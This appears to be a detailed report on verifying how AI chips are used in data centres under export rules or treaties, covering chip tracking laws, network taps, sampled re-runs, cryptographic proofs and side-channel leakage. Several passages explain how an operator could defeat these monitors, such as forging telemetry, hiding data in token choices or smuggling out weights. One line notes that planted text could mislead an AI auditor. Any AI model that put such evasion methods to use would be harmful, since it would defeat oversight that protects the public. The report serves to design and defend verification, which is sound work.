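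Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report from December, described Nvidia software that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based services. At the time, Nvidia said customers would choose whether to install it, and denied that its GPUs contained tracking hardware or kill switches, which some buyers feared.

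A year later, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips are where they should be. An executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval, but that honest customers already faced a new layer of checks.

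The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about a fifth as many chips as Amazon's Indiana site had in October 2025. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the requirement, listed the chips it covers or explained what happens to companies that refuse.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* links the bill to a congressional report that concluded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. The bill would also require chip makers to pass on credible information about diverted chips.

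*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the act, which gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips in foreign countries. Timed messages and periodic audits at the buyer's site would both qualify, and the department would choose. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move chips before an expected audit. The experience of nuclear inspectors supports this objection, but the department could largely solve the problem by ordering audits at random times.

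The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia's decision to require foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence weakens the industry's objection, at least for rough locations and new chips.

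On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that the Act changed little in negotiations. It would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

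The Act would help a verifier locate exported chips, which is one part of Shavit's design. It wouldn't show what the chips are computing, and it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the largest known training runs take place.

### Whose machine makes the report

The main weakness of all this software is that the operator controls the computer that reports the results. How much this matters depends on who might cheat. A customer who rents chips controls only its own programs, while the cloud provider reads the chips' counters through software the customer can't reach. A telemetry classifier could work there without new hardware, provided the cloud provider is honest. If providers shared the results, it could also help them notice a training run that a customer had split among several of them.

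An owner that runs its own data centre could forge the readings, as Gargiulo and Kulp warned. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to such an owner only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. Rahman and Tajdari describe three protections that a system would need.

| Protection | What it would prevent | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| A protected path for reading the chip's counters | False values at the source | Proposed, and not part of Nvidia's published service |
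| Readings signed by the chip, each tied to a fresh request | Substituted readings, or old ones sent again | Nvidia's newest chips sign integrity measurements, but the company doesn't describe signing telemetry |
| Attestation of the monitoring software itself | A modified classifier that ignores training | Nvidia attests the GPU's configuration, which doesn't include a regulator's classifier |

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that hardware security is now the unsolved problem, and ask whether anyone can build chips secure enough for their classifier. Other researchers are looking for signals, such as how long particular operations take, that remain useful when the verifier can't trust the chip's counters.

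Better signatures would not fully protect against a determined owner. According to Shavit, hardware security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation and firmware checks. But most such attacks leave physical damage, so Shavit proposes that inspectors examine the sampled chips for tampering. Tamper-evident packaging would make this easier, and an operator that didn't want inspectors in its data centre could send the chips to a neutral site.

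Readings from outside the chip provide another check. If a verifier had its own power meter, false telemetry would have to match the site's actual electricity use. Rahman and Tajdari made this comparison on a small scale, checking one desktop GPU's reported power against a plug-in meter for 49 workloads.

The manufacturer is also a concern because it writes the firmware and holds the signing keys. Shavit notes that a verifier might suspect the manufacturer of colluding with the operator to build in a way to disable the logging. A government could more easily rule this out for a company under its own laws than for one in a rival state.

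Hardware protections would also come too late for chips already in use. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit warned that many lacked the necessary security features, which manufacturers might not be able to add. Owners of H100s and H200s could run Nvidia's telemetry software, but a rival state would need meters and inspectors to check the software's reports.

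## Network taps and re-running sampled work

An operator can falsify what its chips report, but a verifier can use its own equipment to record the data the chips exchange with the outside world. Hidden work is of little use to an operator who can't get the results out of the building. A network tap fingerprints all the outgoing traffic, and the verifier re-runs a random sample of the declared jobs on separate machines to check the declarations. If the declared jobs account for all the traffic, the results of an undeclared job can't have left over the tapped network.

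Naci Cankaya of MIRI combined these steps in 2026 in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft open to corrections from specialists. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which the operator and the verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world, and the operator will cheat if it expects not to be caught. Nobody has built the whole system, which is meant to fit existing data centres, use parts already on sale and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

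### One request, from the tap to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request goes to a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred chips connected to the outside only through tapped cables.

1. The tap copies the request on its way in and the answer on its way out, along with everything else on the cable. It is a simple device that runs no software, and it can't tell where one customer's request ends and the next begins.
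2. The tap computes a hash for each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator receives a copy of them, recomputes them from its own record of the traffic and confirms that nothing else has left.
3. The operator keeps the data. It can also give the verifier a manifest, a list of what each range of hashes contains, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.
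4. Days or months later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends the list over a one-way link to a few isolated machines in the operator's building.
5. The operator gives those machines the data behind the chosen hashes, along with whatever they need to repeat the work, such as the model's weights and the software version.
6. Three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each check the data against the hashes and re-run the model on the customer's request.
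7. Each computer then screens the job against the agreement's rules. It might check that the model is on an approved list, that the job was inference and that the customer was not doing anything banned.
8. If the three verdicts match, both sides receive a short result. When nothing is wrong, this could be just the list of hashes checked.

The contract never leaves the building, and the operator can't replace it with a more harmless-looking text because the new text wouldn't match the hash the verifier already holds. The verifier can also return to old hashes with better screening software, so an operator who cheats would have to fool future software as well as today's.

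An operator fails the check if it can't produce data that matches a hash. If the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job, or something may have malfunctioned. If the three computers disagree, they release nothing. Cankaya would investigate both a different answer and a disagreement between the computers, but leaves the procedure open, treating it as partly a political question.

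Sampling means that inspectors need to re-run only a small share of the work. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. By the formula that inspectors would use for chips, randomly checking 3,000 of those requests, or one in nearly six million, would have a 95% chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records.

This guarantee covers only the traffic. Someone could secretly train a model on a pod during quiet hours and send nothing out until the weights were finished, so the system also has to make it very hard to smuggle out a large file.

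### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The two sides could instead build one data centre that both trust. Cankaya's MIRI colleagues Scher and Thiergart think this might require a new building in a neutral country and years of collaboration. Both would have to be confident that no company in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron or Intel, had put a weakness into the chips.

Cankaya recommends that researchers give this goal a very low priority. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the pattern of chemical impurities in its silicon, which adds no parts and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides in a treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

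In the MIRI design, each side therefore relies on its own computers and checks the output of the other's. The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple enough to inspect. One is an optical splitter, two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. A splitter on the verifier's cable gives the operator exactly the same signal as the verifier, and it has no processor to tamper with.

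The operator might still suspect that the verifier's tap hides messages in the timing of the hashes or in subtle properties of the light. To prevent this, the operator's own equipment receives the hashes, turns them into electrical signals and sends them on at regular or random intervals. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's tap, which can confirm that the operator has not altered the hashes.

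The verifier also worries that the operator could hide messages in its network traffic, because some packet fields hold arbitrary numbers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, describes a device at the edge of the data centre that overwrites these numbers with random ones. The two sides generate the random numbers together, since either could hide a message in them if it chose them alone. For example, suppose the operator's machine picks 1011 and the verifier's picks 0110. Each machine first commits to its number, so that it can't change it later, and then reveals it. The device writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. The result is random if either side picked at random.

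The re-run needs fast AI chips, which nobody can secure to this standard. Each side's small trusted computer would therefore pass the work to an ordinary AI chip and withhold the answer the operator had recorded. Without that answer, a sabotaged chip couldn't fake a match, so it would have to do the calculation.

### When the same job gives different answers

Re-running a job is a good test only if an honest job gives the same result both times, and AI jobs often don't. Chips round every result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. A chip that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, so subtracting 1,000 then leaves 0. If it subtracts 1,000 before adding 0.4, it gets 0.4. Serving software changes the order of its additions depending on how many requests it is processing together, and a tiny difference can lead the model to choose another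 word. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with the randomness in word choice switched off, produced 80 different answers.

If the verifier accepts small differences, the operator can use them to send hidden messages, for example by choosing between two equally acceptable words to stand for a 0 or a 1. *Fingerprinting* puts the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token after checking. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and the operator controls every answer. But the leak is far larger than the others that remain. Faking machine failures, for instance, would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

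Karvonen and colleagues allow these differences within limits. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. If the operator and the verifier use the same starting number for the random noise, they should pick the same token unless the top scores are almost tied. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. For each remaining token, the verifier measures how far its score fell below that of the token the verifier would have picked, and averages this over many tokens.

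The test adds no overhead for the operator, and the verifier can usually check an answer three to five times as fast as a model writes one, because it can process the whole text at once. With 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a cheaper version with its weights compressed to four bits. It was weaker when the operator and verifier used different chips. For one model, the rounding differences between an A100 and an H200 largely hid a small change in how randomly the software chose words.

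*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes removing the differences between runs altogether. Cankaya ran several families of models with ordinary serving software and got bit-for-bit identical results whenever the chip model, the software and the number of requests processed together were the same. The only true randomness came from some routines for compressed weights, in which parts of the chip add to the same total in an order that varies. An operator could avoid these routines and record how many requests it processed together at each step.

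Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia chip models on an ordinary processor, so the verifier may not need the same chips as the operator. The program predicted every bit of a calculation for a model with 4 billion weights. It is a proof of concept that has not been optimised for speed and covers only inference.

### What engineers have built

The engineering company Amodo Design is building a pilot that uses network taps and the DiFR test on a rack of H200s, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post on its blog. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring on those racks and publishes the results, including failures.

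Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of the fingerprinting step on a server with 32 processor cores, which received data at up to 400 gigabits a second, a common speed inside AI data centres. The fastest methods kept up when packets held 1,500 bytes or more, but none kept up with packets of 512 bytes or fewer. This matters for chatbots, which typically send each token in a separate packet of about 200 bytes. A data centre's connection to the outside often runs at 100 gigabits a second, which would be easier. Amodo also plans to try specialised circuits.

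The two methods that performed best, AES-GMAC and SipHash, depend on a secret key. Amodo sees this as a possible advantage, because only the verifier's device could produce a valid fingerprint. In the MIRI design, however, the operator recomputes every fingerprint and would need the key, and neither method is meant to be secure against someone who has the key. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes. A tap that runs slower than hoped is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental one. Cankaya considers fast hashing in specialised circuits mostly solved as research but knows of no product that does it.

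The device that cleans and fingerprints outgoing traffic is still a design. Its inventors simulated the cleaning step in software at about 39 million bits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have cleaned traffic at full speed with a modified network switch. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an earlier research note by Cankaya, estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself.

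Another possible safeguard is to erase the chips' memory regularly, so that a hidden training run loses its progress. The verifier fills the memory with random data and asks for parts of it back at short notice. An operator that had kept something else there couldn't answer correctly in time. In *Memory Wipes*, Amodo estimated from tests on H200s that a wipe would take about 24 hours for a newer GB200 system, mostly because disks are slow to write to, or 43 minutes for one of its trays without the disks.

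The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three requirements, at least one of which its author would need to see met to be confident that checks on inference would substantially slow secret training: proof that accounts for more than 95% of a site's computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or re-runs that cut the hidden capacity of the outputs below 0.01%. The author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Amodo's wipes are too slow, and the 0.1 bits per token above is about 0.5% of the most that a token could carry. If the essay measures capacity in the same way, that is about 50 times too much. Cankaya's exact re-runs could in principle meet the re-run requirement, but nobody has shown this on a working cluster.

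*Fides*, an open-source software version of such a tap, summarises Amodo's own assessment of 17 pieces of engineering work that the approach needs. Six had not started and seven were not on track.

### Alternatives to tapping and re-running inference

Most of this work concerns inference, which a small pod can do by itself. To cover a training run, the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one pod or tap the links inside it. Baker and colleagues think tapping links between servers is feasible, but tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult.

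Researchers have proposed several other ways to check training or to make it impractical.

| Approach | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running parts of a training run | The declared data and settings produced the model | Whether other chips trained something else |
| A secure processor beside each chip | What that chip computed | Anything about chips without one |
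| Limits on data rates | Groups of chips couldn't efficiently train a very large model together | What work each group did |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The operator did a particular computation correctly | Whether the operator did other, undeclared work |

### Re-running parts of a training run

Shavit's chip logs need a way to prove that a training transcript is genuine, and the usual candidate is proof-of-learning. The verifier picks some pairs of consecutive saved copies of the weights from the transcript, repeats the training from the earlier copy in each pair, and compares the result with the later one.

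Suppose a 90-day run on 16,000 chips saves its weights 900 times, once every 2.4 hours. If the operator trains on forbidden data for one week and declares something else, the declarations for about 70 of the intervals between saves are false. Re-running 37 random intervals would repeat about 4% of the training and have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 70. A verifier with 1,600 chips could do this in roughly five weeks if its smaller cluster ran as efficiently. If only one day of training were falsely declared, the same checks would detect it about a third of the time.

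Small differences cause more trouble in training than in inference because each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so errors can grow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) identifies training on different types of GPU as the main difficulty. It describes a way to settle disputes when an auditor repeats the whole run. The two sides compare their weights halfway through to learn which half contains the first disagreement, then repeat the comparison within that half. This finds the first disputed step among 350,000 in at most 19 comparisons, and a referee needs to check only that step. *Verde* (2025) uses a similar referee. According to Cankaya, it gets identical results from different Nvidia chips by fixing the order of additions and using higher precision.

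*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a check that allows small numerical differences between the original work and a re-run. A customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model can re-run blocks of the work inside a protected area of a processor and check that the results are close enough. The blocks are independent, so many machines can check them at once. This suits customers who want to confirm they got what they paid for, but a rival state would worry about what a determined operator could hide within the tolerance.

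In April 2026, Ansari rated proof-of-learning as still needing research and development. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports a working prototype for re-running inference, but it also lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

### A secure processor beside each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, or FlexHEG, is a proposal to put a small secure processor next to each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would monitor the chip's incoming and outgoing data and sign a record of it. According to Ansari, it could count the operations in a training run without counting any twice, record hashes of the training data and show, by accounting for the chip's capacity, that the chip did not do certain kinds of work. The second report in the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), discusses building the processor into new chips, adding it to existing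 ones or adapting the network controller that connects a chip to the rest of the cluster.

FlexHEG would give a verifier much finer evidence than a tap at the edge of a building, because it would cover the traffic between chips during training. It would also be much harder to trust, because a rival state would have to trust the design, the factory and the enclosure, a problem the MIRI system is designed to avoid. Ansari again rates it as requiring research and development, so there is no reliable figure for how much it would slow the chips. One of the zero-knowledge proposals estimates that it would take six to ten years to design, certify and install custom chips for verification. An open design would remove the need to trust one company, but the proposal estimates that it would take even longer, because states would have to agree on it.

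### Limiting the data rate between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart proposed slow links between groups of chips. These would hamper ordinary training, but training methods that communicate rarely could get around them. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* tries to make those methods impractical too.

Lucid's example uses pods of 72 chips, each with a link limited to an average of 1 gigabit a second. At full load, the most demanding customers would need about half of that. A router sends each request to a random pod, and pods can't contact one another directly. If an operator split a model's layers among 100 pods, one pod's output would reach the pod with the next layers in only 1 of every 100 attempts.

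The pods also have too little memory. Lucid considers a model with 60 trillion weights, which it takes to be ten times the size of today's largest. Holding a single copy during training would require the memory of at least 36 pods, and low-communication methods such as DiLoCo need a full copy in every group. Lucid estimates that secret training would be at least 350 times less efficient than training on an ordinary cluster. A run that would normally occupy 32,000 chips for three months would need about 11 million chips to finish in the same time, or nearly 90 years on the original 32,000.

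The AI model Claude Fable produced this analysis, which makes assumptions that favour the cheat. Lucid plans a test version of the system but has not built or attacked one. The penalty would be a tenth as large if the limit were 10 gigabits instead of one. It would also be smaller for smaller models. For example, a model with 405 billion weights needs about 6.5 terabytes of memory during training. Each pod has 13.5 terabytes, so it could hold the full copy that DiLoCo needs. Lucid accepts that re-running sampled work gives stronger evidence, especially against training runs of this size.

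This approach is simple because the verifier never needs the weights, customers' data or a re-run. Without a re-run, rounding differences don't matter. The main burden is adapting the software around the model. Web searches, code and other tools would have to run outside the pod and return their results as new requests, which Lucid thinks most developers could manage with modest changes. A limit of this kind would not stop the pods from generating synthetic data or running AI systems that do research.

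### Proofs instead of re-runs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. An operator could prove that a model with a particular hash gave a particular answer, and the verifier would learn nothing else about the weights. Cankaya would adopt such proofs if they required little enough computation, because they would make the isolated machines and their safeguards against leaks unnecessary.

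Proving a computation still takes at least 10,000 times as much compute as the computation itself, according to Verde. For a model with only 125 million weights, proving one forward pass takes over a minute and proving one training step takes about 15 minutes. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens.

Proving only a random sample of requests reduces the computation needed. At zkLLM's speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests were false. Those 100 GPUs would be one in 2,000 at Cankaya's 200,000-chip site. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as much computation, based on how zkLLM's requirements grew with smaller models.

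Most such systems prove a slightly different computation from the one the chip did, because the proofs use whole numbers and AI chips round decimals. The difference is small for a single answer, but a proof of training has to confirm a long sequence of steps exactly. In a June 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving the chip's actual arithmetic, including the rounding.

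The operator would publish hashes of the model's design, its starting weights and its training data before training begins. During training, it would publish hashes of the intermediate results at every step, while taps fingerprinted the traffic between servers. The auditor could then pick a step and ask about individual numbers in it. The operator would repeat the step on its own chips and prove that those numbers follow from the published hashes. If the auditor checked 4,605 numbers chosen at random, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the results would be about one in 10²⁰.

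The proof could also include a running total of operations and a commitment to keep that total below a limit set at the start. A regulator could then check a compute threshold without seeing the model or relying on the developer's figure. None of the laws described earlier makes this possible. The regulator would still need the taps to confirm that no other run took place.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give identical results every time. They base that part of the estimate on tests with eight H100s, in which a model with 7 billion weights ran 1.6–8.2% slower. Some ways of splitting a model across the chips in a server would add far more to the cost, because the settings that make results repeatable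 cut the bandwidth between chips by 64–89%.

They expect a working proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 problems to solve first. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, where a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. They write that nobody has done this for a model with even a million weights. They apparently mean with real chip arithmetic, since they also describe a system that used whole-number approximations to prove fine-tuning steps for a model with 13 billion weights.

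Even if it succeeds, the first version would cover only pre-training in a single data centre, and only for models that use all their weights for every token. That leaves out reinforcement learning and many of today's leading models.

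## What monitoring can leak and how it can be attacked

An operator that lets a verifier in may reveal more than the verifier needs to know. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, because the openness that shows a state is complying may also make it less secure. They regard it as the central political obstacle to some agreements, since militaries and intelligence agencies also use AI and a treaty might have to cover their work.

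### Three kinds of harm

Suppose the drug company from the earlier example has finished its protein model and now lets hospitals query it. The data centre it rents from contains a verifier's instruments. If the readings help a rival reconstruct the model, the company loses a trade secret, such as the weights, the code or the training data. If they reveal what a hospital asked about a patient, they harm people who never agreed to any monitoring. If an intruder gets into the servers through one of the instruments, every customer at the site is less safe.

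These harms need different precautions. Weights fill a very large file, so limiting how much data an instrument can send protects them well. This does little to protect a hospital's question, which may take only a few hundred bits. Even a thermometer, which measures nothing secret, could weaken a site's security if it had a network connection.

| Instrument | What an honest verifier learns | What a dishonest one might learn | What limits this |
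|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | Number and type of chips, wiring, power capacity | Building layout, suppliers, security routines, whatever staff let slip | Escorts and an agreed list of rooms and questions |
| Facility meter | Total power draw, and whether a large training run seems to be under way | When the company trains, how busy it is, when new hardware starts up | Slow readings that mix all the site's jobs together |
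| Chip probe | Whether a chip is training or serving users | Parts of a model's design, and possibly more | Analysis inside the device, which sends out only a result |
| Telemetry | Chip use, memory, temperature, sometimes location | Which software the servers run and how they connect, which would help an intruder | Open-source software and a short list of permitted readings |
| Network tap | Hashes that fix what passed along the cable | The traffic itself, if the device could send it out, and its volume and timing | The operator's own copy of everything the tap sends |
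| Re-execution | Whether a sampled job matches its declaration and the rules | Weights, code and customers' text | Isolated machines on site and a very short agreed answer |

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility meter but tested only how well it detects training, so the entries for the meter are inferred from what its readings contain. Re-execution sends out the least information, but the machines that do it handle the most sensitive data.

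### What a chip's signals reveal

A chip's electrical current and radio emissions change with the calculation it is doing. Security engineers call such a trace a side channel, and they studied side channels long before anyone proposed using them to monitor AI. Gargiulo and Kulp, whose training detector relies on the same effect, cite several teams that have used side channels to recover the architecture of neural networks, meaning the number, type and size of their layers, and some that have recovered weights.

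Other teams have reconstructed users' text from mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of their many sections. The choice of sections depends on the token, so anyone who can tell which sections are active learns something about the words. Kulp co-wrote one of these studies, which reports that the choices reveal almost as much as the text itself.

*Kraken* (Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extends this research to the emissions of large language models. The team found that a consumer Nvidia GPU leaks some information even at a distance, which they believe nobody had shown before for such models. This proof of concept doesn't establish that anyone could copy a whole model from far away. A company that has lightly adapted a public model may be more exposed than one that trained its own, because the part it needs to keep secret is much smaller.

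*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports extracting both users' prompts and the model's answers from devices that run a language model outside a data centre. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting a model's weights by analysing power use is harder than people think. The evidence that outsiders can learn a model's design therefore looks stronger than the evidence that they can steal its weights. A single request should be harder to pick out in a data centre, where a chip works on many users' requests at once and thousands of other chips run beside it.

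Encrypted network traffic still leaks information because an observer can see the size and timing of each packet. Chatbots usually send their answers a little at a time, and *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes classifiers that use the resulting packet patterns to infer whether a conversation is about a chosen topic, such as political dissent or a health condition. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, adds that a chatbot's response time can also reveal information about other people's prompts. Neither attack requires breaking into the chatbot or the user's computer.

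These findings matter for monitoring because a verifier's sensor would be closer to the chips than most attackers could get, and would stay there for months with the operator's permission. A sensor precise enough to distinguish training from inference may well pick up other information too. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier needs only a few numbers from each recording, but anyone who has the full recording can analyse it for other purposes.

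### How much each output could carry

An operator can calculate an upper limit on how much information monitoring could leak by counting the bits it sends out. A model with 405 billion weights in 16-bit precision takes up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. The table shows the shortest time in which different monitoring outputs could leak that many bits, if each reading is 16 bits and contains only weights.

| Output | Bits per second | Time to carry the weights |
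|---|---|---|
| Chip probe, 10 million readings a second | 160 million | 11 hours |
| The same probe with 1 reading in 256 | 625,000 | 4 months |
| Facility meter, 2 readings a second | 32 | 6,400 years |
| A yes-or-no alarm every five minutes | 0.003 | 62 million years |

Ordinary readings would leak far more slowly, since most of their content is unrelated to the weights. The limit matters more for a device built to cheat, which could deliberately hide stolen data in its readings.

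Such a limit protects small secrets much less. A description of a model's architecture might take 10,000 bits, which the facility meter could send in about five minutes. A single bit could reveal, for example, whether a military project is using the site this week.

### Safeguards and what they cost in detection

The simplest safeguard is to take coarser readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when they thinned the probe's readings 256-fold. But they did not test what an outsider could still learn about the model from the thinned recordings, and the low frequencies that reveal training may also reveal the model's secrets.

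The verifier can also use fewer sensors, such as one per rack instead of one per chip. Baker and colleagues think this could work if the parties accept larger errors. A single meter for the whole site reveals the least, but operators who smooth their power use can unintentionally hide training from it.

A device can also send only an alarm, without its readings. Cankaya proposes this for sensors that listen for suspicious radio or sound signals, which might mean that someone is smuggling data past the network taps. The verifier then can't look at the reading behind an alarm. At a few false alarms a day, as with the simulated facility meter, it would have to ignore them or ask the operator for more information each time. It also couldn't reanalyze old readings with better software. The operator could store the readings and give the verifier their hashes, as it would with network traffic, and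 then release the relevant readings in a dispute.

The operator also needs to know exactly what sets off the alarm. Otherwise the verifier could program the device to signal something else, such as which model is running. But knowing what sets off the alarm would also tell a cheating operator what to avoid.

Cankaya's rule for traffic and re-execution is that confidential data never leaves the building, even when encrypted. The verifier therefore can't take the evidence away and study it with methods it would rather keep secret. The trusted computers would check that both sides had signed a test program before running it, so the operator could examine the test first.

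Every monitored site would also need its own testing room, and Cankaya points out that more rooms mean more places where data could leak. Fewer, shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the data would have to travel to them. Baker and colleagues describe a room where the verifier supplies and guards the computers, while the operator controls everything that goes in or out, if necessary with walls that block radio signals. The operator would check that nobody leaves with a storage device and that the screens show only what they should.

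Monitoring can be designed to release only very short answers. Cankaya cites *Agentic Witnessing*, a design in which an AI auditor reads private files and replies only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most two bits, but a thousand well-chosen questions could extract up to 2,000 bits, so the two sides would have to agree on the subject and number of questions. The auditor can also make mistakes, and text planted in the files might mislead it.

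Cankaya suggests that the operator could insist on inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another, so that a spy would have to deceive or recruit several colleagues. Baker and colleagues would limit staff interviews to a narrow list of topics, and they note that nuclear inspectors have worked with host-country escorts for decades. A surprise visit is harder to keep secret when more people know the plan, because any of them could warn the site. Limiting interview topics also stops inspectors from following up on anything unexpected.

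Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that visiting a data centre doesn't also mean visiting a military base. This precaution doesn't weaken detection.

### Fears on both sides of a device

Operators fear that monitoring devices will have hidden functions. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, a tap or sensor could contain functions for spying or sabotage. They suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design, which each side has examined. The operator could then scan the delivered devices and take some apart to confirm that they match the design.

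Sampling works less well for finding tampered sensors than for finding a hidden training run, because a spy may need only one device. Suppose the verifier delivers 2,600 rack sensors for a site that needs 2,300, and the operator picks 300 at random to cut open. The operator would almost certainly find a tampered sensor if the verifier had altered 1% of them, but would have only about a one-in-nine chance if it had altered just one.

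The operator therefore also has to limit what an installed device can do. Baker and colleagues would physically restrict each device to sending an agreed amount and kind of data, and in many cases disconnect it from the internet. These limits would make it harder for the device to leak secrets and would stop the verifier from sending one command to many devices, a possible means of sabotage.

Taps on the links between chips create another risk. Baker and colleagues explain that the taps are useful only if the data is unencrypted or the verifier has the key, so an operator that encrypts this traffic to protect itself from hackers would have to stop encrypting it or share the key.

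Verifiers worry that the operator will falsify or block the device's reports. Security features built into chips have a poor record. According to Baker and colleagues, in 2024 researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data and software on a chip, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues consider separate monitoring devices easier to secure because they can be simple and don't have to be fast, though such devices have been broken too.

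A device is hard to silence unnoticed if the verifier expects messages from it. In Cankaya's design the tap sends hashes continuously, so a gap would be obvious. An operator would instead have to make the tap produce false hashes that would still pass checks years later. Publishing the design has the drawback that the operator could practise in secret on a copy, but each attempt would have to defeat every layer of protection.

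Machines also fail on their own, and a verifier can't always tell a fault from an attack. Cankaya warns that a cheat could dismiss a real detection as a malfunction, while a verifier who treated every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. He proposes studying the system's typical errors before relying on it and agreeing on stages of investigation in advance. A reader who commented on his draft thought this left the problem largely unsolved. If the system raises many false alarms, a cheat can keep its violations small enough to be mistaken for them.

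Faults can also leak information in the other direction. The computers that check a re-run withhold their answer when they disagree, so a dishonest verifier could send one bit by making its own computer fail on purpose. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on an acceptable number of faults and investigate if there are more.

How much leakage is tolerable depends on who benefits. An operator might try to send the results of secret work past the taps, but Cankaya thinks hidden channels can realistically be kept below about a thousand bits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send out. A testing room needs much stricter limits, because the verifier's computers there handle weights and customers' data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room might need only three racks of equipment, so the operator could guard it far more closely than a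 whole data centre.

### The H20 dispute

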